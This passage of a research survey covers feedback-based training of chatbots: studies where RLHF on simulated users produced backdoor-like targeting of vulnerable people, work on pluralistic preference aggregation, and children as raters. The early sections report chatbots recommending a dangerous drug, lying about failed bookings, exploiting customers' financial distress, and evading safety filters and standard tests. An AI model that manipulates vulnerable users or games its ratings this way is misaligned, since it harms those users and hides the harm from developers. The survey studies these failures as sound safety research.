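Many people who ask for help with a drinking problem would dislike a chatbot that told them to drink. Williams and Carroll's team therefore split the therapy users into those who were gameable and those who were not. In the conversations about overspending, for example, the team told the model playing a gameable user that she wanted the chatbot to affirm her decision to overspend, and told the model playing any other user that she wanted the chatbot to talk her out of it. The chatbot also received notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier sessions. The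 notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. The researchers also tested the chatbot on pairs of users who differed only in the character traits that made one of them gameable, and it encouraged that user's harmful habits while helping the other.

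A small calculation shows why the reward favours this. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement 8 and candid advice 3, and that all other users do the reverse. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

- candid with everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
- encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 = 3.10
- encouraging with gameable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 8 = 8.00

Telling users apart raises the average reward by only 0.10, but it doesn't lower the reward from the other 98% of users, so no part of the reward penalizes it.

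Training can pick up such a small gain because it learns from individual conversations. The paper's outline of the method ranks all the conversations in a round together. With the ratings above, a candid chatbot would get a 3 from every gameable user and an 8 from everyone else. The gameable users' conversations would all be in the bottom sixteenth (6.25%), which supplies the thumbs-down examples, so 2% of users would account for about a third of those examples. Real ratings vary more, which would weaken this effect, but people who are unusually displeased by candour would still have disproportionate influence.

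### How much the chatbot must know

The calculation assumes that the chatbot can identify gameable users with certainty. If it can't, encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise that probability above 50%. Notes that describe someone as gullible could easily be that informative, but a real user's messages may not be.

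Williams and colleagues expected the objection that the notes effectively labelled the gameable users, so they tested other cues. When revealing opening messages replaced the notes, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the messages revealed little, it struggled to tell users apart after one turn but could do so after two. When both groups started with identical information, it had to work out the difference during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use colour preference to tell them apart. It can therefore target gameable users without a concept of vulnerability, as long as it has a cue that predicts their ratings.

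These variations only partly answer the objection, because half of their users were gameable. With an even split, any clue that points the right way makes the correct type of user more likely than the other. The researchers expect the 75% and 20% to change with the share of gameable users, and weak clues remain untested when only 2% of users are gameable.

A later experiment suggests what happens when a chatbot can't tell users apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. It then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people the community had judged to be at fault. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training made the chatbot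 side with at-fault writers 3 to 4 percentage points more often.

The model could still distinguish at-fault writers from blameless ones as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily. Asking to be told if they were wrong hardly helped the at-fault writers. Endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot mostly behaved like Williams and Carroll's. It endorsed at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault writers less often than before training. Users' desire for validation can therefore lead to concentrated harm to a few people or milder harm to everyone, depending on what information the chatbot has about each user's goal. If 2% of users wanted validation, the milder effect would be less than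 one percentage point, assuming the trend continues below 12%, the smallest share tested.

### Personalisation as a source of clues

Memory and personalisation could therefore lead to selective harm. A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, so training on her choices can only teach tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's own ratings come with information about her, such as her history, worries and writing style. The user personas in RLHI are an example of such information.

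Williams and Carroll's team compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings produced the behaviour, and the trigger was a type of person. A user could in principle cause the same problem for herself by rewarding a chatbot for harmful advice, which it would then give only to people with her profile.

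*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it built the profiles poorly.

### Why average scores missed the harm

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 80% of gameable users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are gameable, 1.6% of all its replies are harmful, and a tester who reads a hundred replies may see one or two harmful ones. If the tester instead uses prompts that contain no sign of a gameable user, none of the replies will be harmful.

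The trained chatbots behaved this way. When a user asked whether to try a dangerous drug, one chatbot with no notes about the user strongly advised against it. After the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth, the same chatbot recommended the drug.

Standard tests detected little of the harmful behaviour. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, which checked whether a chatbot changed its quiz answers to match a user's guess and whether it praised a poem or an argument more when the user said she liked it. A third test measured toxic language. Scores often barely changed even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Poor generalisation can't fully explain this, since some of the harmful behaviour did carry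 over to new situations, as when the chatbot trained on advice also lied about bookings.

One response is to tell evaluators more about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that evaluators who knew a user's circumstances gave lower safety scores than those who did not, especially for highly vulnerable users. It recommends reporting results separately by level of vulnerability.

Another approach is to test on real conversations, which Williams and Carroll later worked on at OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately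 difficult prompts.

A random sample of conversations includes vulnerable users in their true proportion, but that proportion is small. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 would include roughly 330 such conversations. That is enough to reveal a common fault if someone examines those 330 separately and the grader recognises the harm.

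### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did not help much, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

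The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather, and the filter often missed this.

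In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless. A plausible explanation is that users rated the more permissive of these replies higher, and the chatbot extrapolated from that pattern. If so, removing the worst examples isn't enough, because the remaining ones still train the chatbot to be more permissive.

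### Were the simulated users realistic?

A language model told to play a user who wants encouragement will reward encouragement far more reliably than a person would. Real users rarely give ratings, and their moods and reasons for rating vary. The researchers reply that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite Wen et al. (2024), in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. That result supports the idea that training can lead models to exploit human raters, but those evaluators were not vulnerable users and the models did not single anyone out.

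The researchers also designed the feedback to be gameable, in places quite heavily. In the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice went on to enjoy it. In the booking setting, the researchers told the chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which comes close to suggesting the lie. They concede that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

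Their main defence is the 2% result, which suggests that only a few users need to resemble the simulated ones. They give four reasons to expect that some will: people like validation, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, they can't see everything the chatbot did, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide good support for the first reason. It is less certain that the chatbot could recognise such people from their messages, or that they would rate replies often enough to affect its training.

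### Newer models and real ratings

In a later study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models use people's disclosures against them. They had 15 models act as a company's assistant, with a hidden instruction to push an option the model would not otherwise recommend. In one example, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the assistant cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

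Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, mentioning money troubles raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no issue did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. An instruction caused this behavior, not training on feedback, so the study shows that many current models can target a vulnerable person, though at least one mostly declines to.

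Sharma and colleagues also examined real user ratings of over 500,000 conversations with Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to judge or act against her own values, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. People can evidently rate a chatbot lower for harm they have noticed, but a thumbs-up given before they notice it cannot reflect that harm.

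These figures don't show that Claude had learned to target anyone, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harmful reply, the model neither strongly favoured nor discouraged such replies. That result is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, but it means the reward model offers little protection against these replies.

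The 2% result may apply to real people who want permission for something they know is bad for them, such as returning to gambling or drugs, and to those who depend on a chatbot so much that they seldom question it. The booking result could apply to anyone who can't check what an assistant has done. Williams and Carroll's team did not test children. A child who trusts a chatbot and reveals her age in her writing might supply both the approving ratings and the clue that she can be swayed, but whether training would exploit this is an open question.

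## A survey of 15,000 people set against 21 language models

Feedback can mislead a developer even when users are honest and hard to manipulate, because people can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tested how much this matters. They asked 15,000 people in five countries which answers to everyday requests they preferred, and compared those choices with what 21 language models wrote. They then offered people a wider choice of answers to build a large preference dataset called Community Alignment.

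### Two dimensions of values

The researchers used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, equality and a say in decisions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey measures behind these dimensions, including the importance of God, trust in other people and willingness to sign a petition.

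For the main survey, Zhang and colleagues chose 60 requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers that reflected different values, and the researchers kept three for each request: one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. Llama's ordinary reply was the fourth option. About 70% of the requests used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

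The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Every participant saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite answer to each. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on a dimension was the average for their answers on that dimension, so someone who picked two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625.

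### What people chose and what the models wrote

People's scores varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. This was unexpected, because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries. The researchers suggest that everyday requests do not bring out those differences the way questions about God or abortion do. If so, building a separate chatbot for each country would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

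The 21 models then answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end of the dimension than the balanced answer did. On answers the researchers had labelled, GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, but only 41% of people's scores fell in the same range. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may differ.

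The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch because it excludes every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary reply, and those choices are evidence that many people like what models already write. People picked that reply 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers had good reason to exclude these choices, since the ordinary reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which often gave people two answers of that kind. When the researchers included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and scores on the secular-rational dimension remained balanced.

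Chance also accounts for some of the variation between people. The average participant saw about 14 requests that used the two dimensions. Without the ordinary replies, the average American would have only five or six scored choices, or about three per dimension. With so few choices, even people with identical values would get different scores. Each model's score was an average over all the requests, which makes the models look more uniform than people.

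### The answers nobody saw

When developers collect preference data, they usually have a model write the competing answers independently, with some randomness in its choice of words. In the study, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival one. Someone who wants a traditional answer but sees four secular ones can only show which she dislikes least.

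Collecting more answers of this kind is an inefficient fix. If 15% of four-answer sets include a traditional answer, and each answer has the same chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 answers per request to include a traditional one 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking the model to write them together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival answer rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Increasing randomness alone did not reliably widen the range of values.

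One of the requests was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one welcomed the chat as a break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o play raters with fixed values, such as one who always chose the most traditional answer. They trained models on these choices. GPT-4o then judged, in that case, how often the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing about the rater's values. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO.

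| Answers the rater chose from | Traditional | Secular-rational | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from one model | 49% | 53% | 51% | 68% |
| Independent, from 21 models | 56% | 53% | 62% | 63% |
| Written together by one model | 81% | 70% | 81% | 96% |

The researchers tried four training methods on models of two sizes. In 31 of 32 comparisons, answers written together gave better results than answers from 21 models. GPT-4o's mistakes about values matter little here, because the question was whether a model could learn whatever GPT-4o preferred. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem, since they tested the remedy on only these two dimensions.

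Other researchers disagree about how uniform models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and found that they often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question always look somewhat alike. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% exceeded the earlier study's similarity threshold. This objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues, who compared the values in the answers rather than their overall similarity. The 2026 paper also found that prompting reliably makes answers more diverse, which supports Zhang and colleagues' remedy.

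### Community Alignment and PRISM

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three answers written together and one ordinary reply. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how people disagree.

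These annotators were a separate group from the 15,000 survey participants, and they were less representative. They all needed some English because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% were men and about four-fifths had finished a degree. People over 55 had trouble with the software, and some needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education and warn against treating it as fully representative.

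The dataset builds on PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave, then wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial topics, and rated answers from 21 models. Unlike most earlier datasets, PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. But its conversations are almost entirely in English, and only one person judged each prompt. The 21-model answers in the table above also came from PRISM, so even its varied raters had a narrow choice.

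### Pooling people who disagree

People may still choose differently when offered a better choice of answers, but RLHF normally fits one reward model to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of this when the choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity.

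They proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

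| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters like A best. It gives each answer a single score, and the scores must account for both B's unanimous win over C and its loss to A. The best fit puts B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C, which implies that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. If the assistant is equally likely to give each answer at first and β is 0.1, it ends up giving B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

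B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. They also give the classic objection that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

C's influence is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, so C should have no chance of winning, but if the developer had left it out, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. The answers a developer includes can therefore decide which of the others wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the rest.

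A routine step in preparing the data can also change which answer wins. Developers often have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. A wins both of its votes and comes first, and the 40% who like it least have no influence on the result.

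Raters who understand the Borda count have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's sum would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users could have one.

Comparisons also do not record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose including the information benefits the 20% who need it by 10 points each and annoys everyone else by 1 point each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

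### Personal models

If pooling is the problem, a developer could train a model for each user. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 of them compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

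After seeing one reply from each, people chose the personal model 32% of the time, the pooled model 29%, the ordinary one 22% and the prompted one 18%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the personal model 5.8 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from the pooled ratings, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

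This suggests that people share many preferences about how a chatbot should answer, but it does not show that pooling is harmless. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the pooled model may have learned what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, which would make it partly personalized already. In the Borda example, by contrast, people disagree about answers to the same question.

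Both trained models were also more sycophantic than the other two and did more to build a relationship with the user, and participants rated replies with these traits more highly. Personal models could make this worse by confirming what each user already believes, and Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit personalisation for this reason. Williams and Carroll's experiment also showed how a chatbot can use personal information to single out people it can sway.

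Participants also found it more acceptable for a chatbot to learn about them from explicit feedback, such as ratings, than to infer their preferences from implicit feedback, such as chat history. On average, they rated the acceptability of explicit methods at 74 out of 100 and implicit methods at 53. Developers who rely on implicit feedback because it is plentiful are using the kind these participants found less acceptable.

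Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did. But when they held their own conversations, they identified a participant's favourite only 32% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. Simulated users may be adequate for comparing chatbots on average, but they poorly predict what one person wants.

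### Distributions and voting rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping one model but having its reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagree or judged by different standards. The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without information on which standard each rater had used.

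A developer can then be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A cautious model did so for 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. Caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm, but when it is about taste, a cautious model favours whatever nobody strongly dislikes, so in the example it would probably still rank B above A.

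Another option is to use a different voting rule, such as Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, rather than giving each answer a single score. In the example, it always chooses A, because A wins both of its contests. If one majority preferred A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, the method would vary its answers instead of picking one arbitrarily. According to Halpern and colleagues, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss in people's average satisfaction. But the 40% who rank A last would still get A every time.

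To protect such minorities, a developer needs more than one comparison from each person. With only one, the developer cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is sharply split, because both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the different groups. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per person.

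### Showing the disagreement

These methods belong to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values conflict. A chatbot could give answer A to 60% of users and answer B to 40%, or let each user choose an outlook. It could also present the whole range of defensible answers to a disputed question, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls Overton pluralism. A user who asks about grief might then see both religious and secular advice.

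*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that varied answers are not enough, because pluralism requires conflicts between values to be visible in the conversation. A chatbot that gives religious advice to one user and secular advice to another may satisfy both without either learning that people disagree. This is a good objection to personal models and random mixtures, but a weaker one to showing several answers side by side.

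*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can produce many answers while relying on one fixed set of categories, and that labels reflect who had the authority to decide what mattered. Community Alignment is open to this criticism. Annotators wrote many of the prompts, but they chose among answers that a single Llama model treated as diverse. Zhang and colleagues did run an earlier study with about 200 people per country, who could write their own answers if none of the options suited them. Based on its results, they focused on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, but they acknowledge that the study may have missed others.

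### Public input into written principles

Companies can also ask the public about the written principles that guide a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an early attempt in October 2023, when Anthropic trained a model on a "constitution" based on public input. The model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own constitution. Written principles are easier for the public to read and debate than thousands of individual choices.

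OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more indirect method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. Three of the answers represented different opinions and the fourth came from GPT-4o, a choice much like the one Zhang and colleagues offered. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

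Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average could result from everyone disagreeing with the rules occasionally or a minority disagreeing with them often, and these two cases call for different responses. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left conflicting preferences for later research.

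Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority over the outcome. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that an automated process like this may not provide enough legitimacy. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) warns that choosing the participants, questions and voting rule already involves value judgements, and that a process can look democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

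OpenAI also notes that participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation. For example, they could say whether a chatbot should write erotica without having to consider the safety of children who might use it.

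## A proposal to build AI together with children

In *Toward children-centric AI*, La Fors (2022), a researcher at the University of Twente, writes that children rarely have a real part in designing AI systems, even the ones they use. She proposes that children aged 7 to 11 help shape what such systems learn. Her son partly inspired the proposal. At eight, he wanted to invent a device that would translate the conversations of trees, because he thought it unfair that people made decisions about trees without knowing their opinions.

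### Growth as the goal

La Fors points out that a machine-learning system can learn from its encounters with children as well as from its original programming. The children are changing too, and she chose this age range because at about seven they begin to reason about right and wrong for themselves instead of just obeying adults. She argues that because the child and the system can affect each other, the purpose of their interaction should be the child's growth.

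She takes this idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that education should aim at lifelong growth. Dewey did not regard immaturity as a defect. He thought that children grow because they depend on others and have plasticity, his term for the ability to learn from experience.

By this standard, European data protection and AI law is too modest, because its main aim is to stop systems from doing harm. La Fors similarly criticises research on bias for usually treating bias as discrimination that developers should remove. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, she uses the word for any preference, and calls a bias positive if it favours including others. For example, a classroom assistant would lose a negative bias if it stopped ignoring a new pupil's accent, and gain a positive one if it learned from the other children to invite her into their game.

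La Fors recommends design sessions in which children work with parents, teachers, companies, officials and researchers. Children might describe how AI has treated them, or invent future situations through play. Their ideas would then inform the design of AI systems and the rules that govern those systems.

The proposal rests on a literature review covering nine fields, from developmental psychology to AI law. La Fors did not test it with children, and she does not explain how a remark about trees would become training data. It is also unclear which of the children's preferences a system should learn. Children also exclude one another, and a system that learned from their behavior on a playground would learn that too. La Fors wants systems to amplify the inclusive preferences and help children cope with the rest, so adults have already chosen inclusion, the value that children are supposed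 to contribute.

### What children asked their toys to be

*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 76 children aged 7 to 9, at five American schools, decided how a chatbot should behave. Each child brought a toy and used a program called ToyTalk to make a chatbot version of it. The children described the toy's job, its personality and what it must not do, and ToyTalk added their answers to the instructions for a small Llama model.

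Most of the children wanted the toy to be kind. Of the 71 designs that the researchers could analyse, 68% included warm qualities such as friendly or caring, and 41% gave the toy the job of helping or looking after people. About 58% included a rule about manners, such as not bullying or saying bad words, and 38% included a rule against hurting anyone. Children rarely asked for intelligence or knowledge. These results are encouraging for La Fors, but the worksheets included lists of words to help the children, and teachers led the sessions. Some answers may reflect what the children thought a school would like.

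The children also used about 61% of their messages to test the toy's knowledge, identity or abilities. Nineteen of the 68 children in this part of the study made a false statement to see whether the toy would go along with it, for instance by naming the wrong day for when the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate its pears.

The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy clearly failed to do what a child expected, such as remembering its name. In 48 of them, the child restated or clarified what she wanted, as in "Your name is Will", and in 17 the child later checked whether the toy had learned. A child changed the toy's settings in only three. The children's corrections were clear and specific feedback, but ToyTalk used them only within the conversation, not to train the model.

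Teenagers have contributed to AI systems in other ways. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a model for detecting risky conversations. Its data included chat logs from 15 young people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, and three adult researchers labelled the conversations. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), 17 teenagers looked for problems in common AI systems, reported what they found and suggested how developers should handle user feedback. In Coyne's terms, the young people in both studies provided evidence but had no authority over what developers did with it.

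### How far to trust a child's rating

Much of the research on children's ratings uses the Smileyometer, a row of five faces on which children show how much fun something was. *Using the Smileyometer to Measure UX with Children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews more than twenty years of its use. In one study, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 or 13 rated a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older ones. In earlier studies of children aged 6 to 10, about 60% chose the top scores both before and after an activity. If a child gives every game five out of five, an AI can't learn from her scores which one she likes best.

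The problem may lie more in the rating scale than in the children. In *Five Degrees of Happiness*, Hall, Hume and Tazzyman asked 71 children aged 9 to 11 to play two versions of a game, one controlled with icons and the other with text menus. The children rated both versions positively, with little difference between them. But when the researchers asked them to put a gold star on their favourite, 92% chose the icons, a clear preference that the ratings had barely shown. In a later test with 29 children, the researchers used five faces, all happy to different degrees, and the children used the whole scale.

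*Measuring food liking in children*, a study of biscuits, also supports using comparisons. At the end, each child chose a packet as a reward, and these choices matched the child's earlier comparisons and rankings better than the ratings. Children over five answered reliably with every method, but those aged four to five did not give repeatable answers. Asking children to compare two answers, as RLHF usually asks people to do, may therefore suit them better than asking for a score.

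Young children don't always choose the top of a scale. *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* analysed health questionnaires from 8,591 children and found that younger children were no more likely than older ones to score at the extremes. In *The emoji scale*, 214 children aged 8 to 11 showed no bias towards any one face. The difference may arise because children in the game studies were rating something in front of the adults who had made it. Hall and colleagues list the wish to please adults among the likely causes of high ratings. There is more reason for caution with children under seven, because *Feasibility, Enjoyment, and Language Comprehension Impact* cites earlier evidence that they give too many positive answers on the Smileyometer.

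Young children may also say yes to whatever an adult asks. The psychologists Heather Fritzley and Kang Lee reported in 2003 that two-year-olds tended to answer yes to yes–no questions, but four- and five-year-olds who understood the question did not. Simple yes-saying should therefore be uncommon in La Fors's age range, but subtler influences remain. Read and Horton describe a study in which children seemed to give fewer extremely positive ratings when a woman's voice presented the scale. A toy that asks for feedback in its own voice might also affect the answers.

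Adults make many of the same errors. They agree with statements out of habit, give the same answer to every question on a page, and rate chatbots higher for taking their side. A developer who rejects children's ratings because of such errors should look just as closely at adults' ratings.

Moral judgements raise a different problem, because a child can report her view accurately and still change it later. In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident and another who broke one while trying to take some jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage, while older children paid more attention to what each boy had meant to do. An assistant that learned right and wrong from six-year-olds might therefore scold a child who caused a large accident more than one who did less damage while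 misbehaving. Adults also consider outcomes, as when courts punish a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than one who gets home safely.

### Wrong answers and changing minds

A nine-year-old might give the top rating to a game she finds dull because she likes the researcher. Her rating misstates her current opinion of the game, and a better question, such as which of two games she would take home, could reveal that. A twelve-year-old who wants a homework assistant to give her finished answers may regret it later, but her ratings accurately reflect what she wants now, so more careful questions would only confirm them.

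A developer can find misreported values by asking the same child in several ways on the same day. Finding values that change would require following her for years, and would show only what she came to want in the life she actually had. It can also be hard to tell misreported values from changing ones by behaviour alone, for the same reason that an observer can't tell the cake-eater's values from her lapses.

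Other people can change what a child likes. IFT's *conducting sensory research with children* describes a 1980 experiment by Leann Birch in which children aged three to five disliked certain vegetables but began choosing them after seeing other children eat them. Their ratings still showed the change weeks later, when the other children were absent. A toy that talks to a child every day might have a similar effect, and if it also learns from her ratings, it could influence the feedback meant to guide it.

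### A reward that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. The assistance game in Minecraft had a hidden goal θ that stayed the same throughout. In their model, θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it can change. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. When the system takes an action a_t in a situation s_t, the probability of what follows is

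T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

so the action can affect both the world and the person. The same event may earn a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another, and the developer has to decide which should count.

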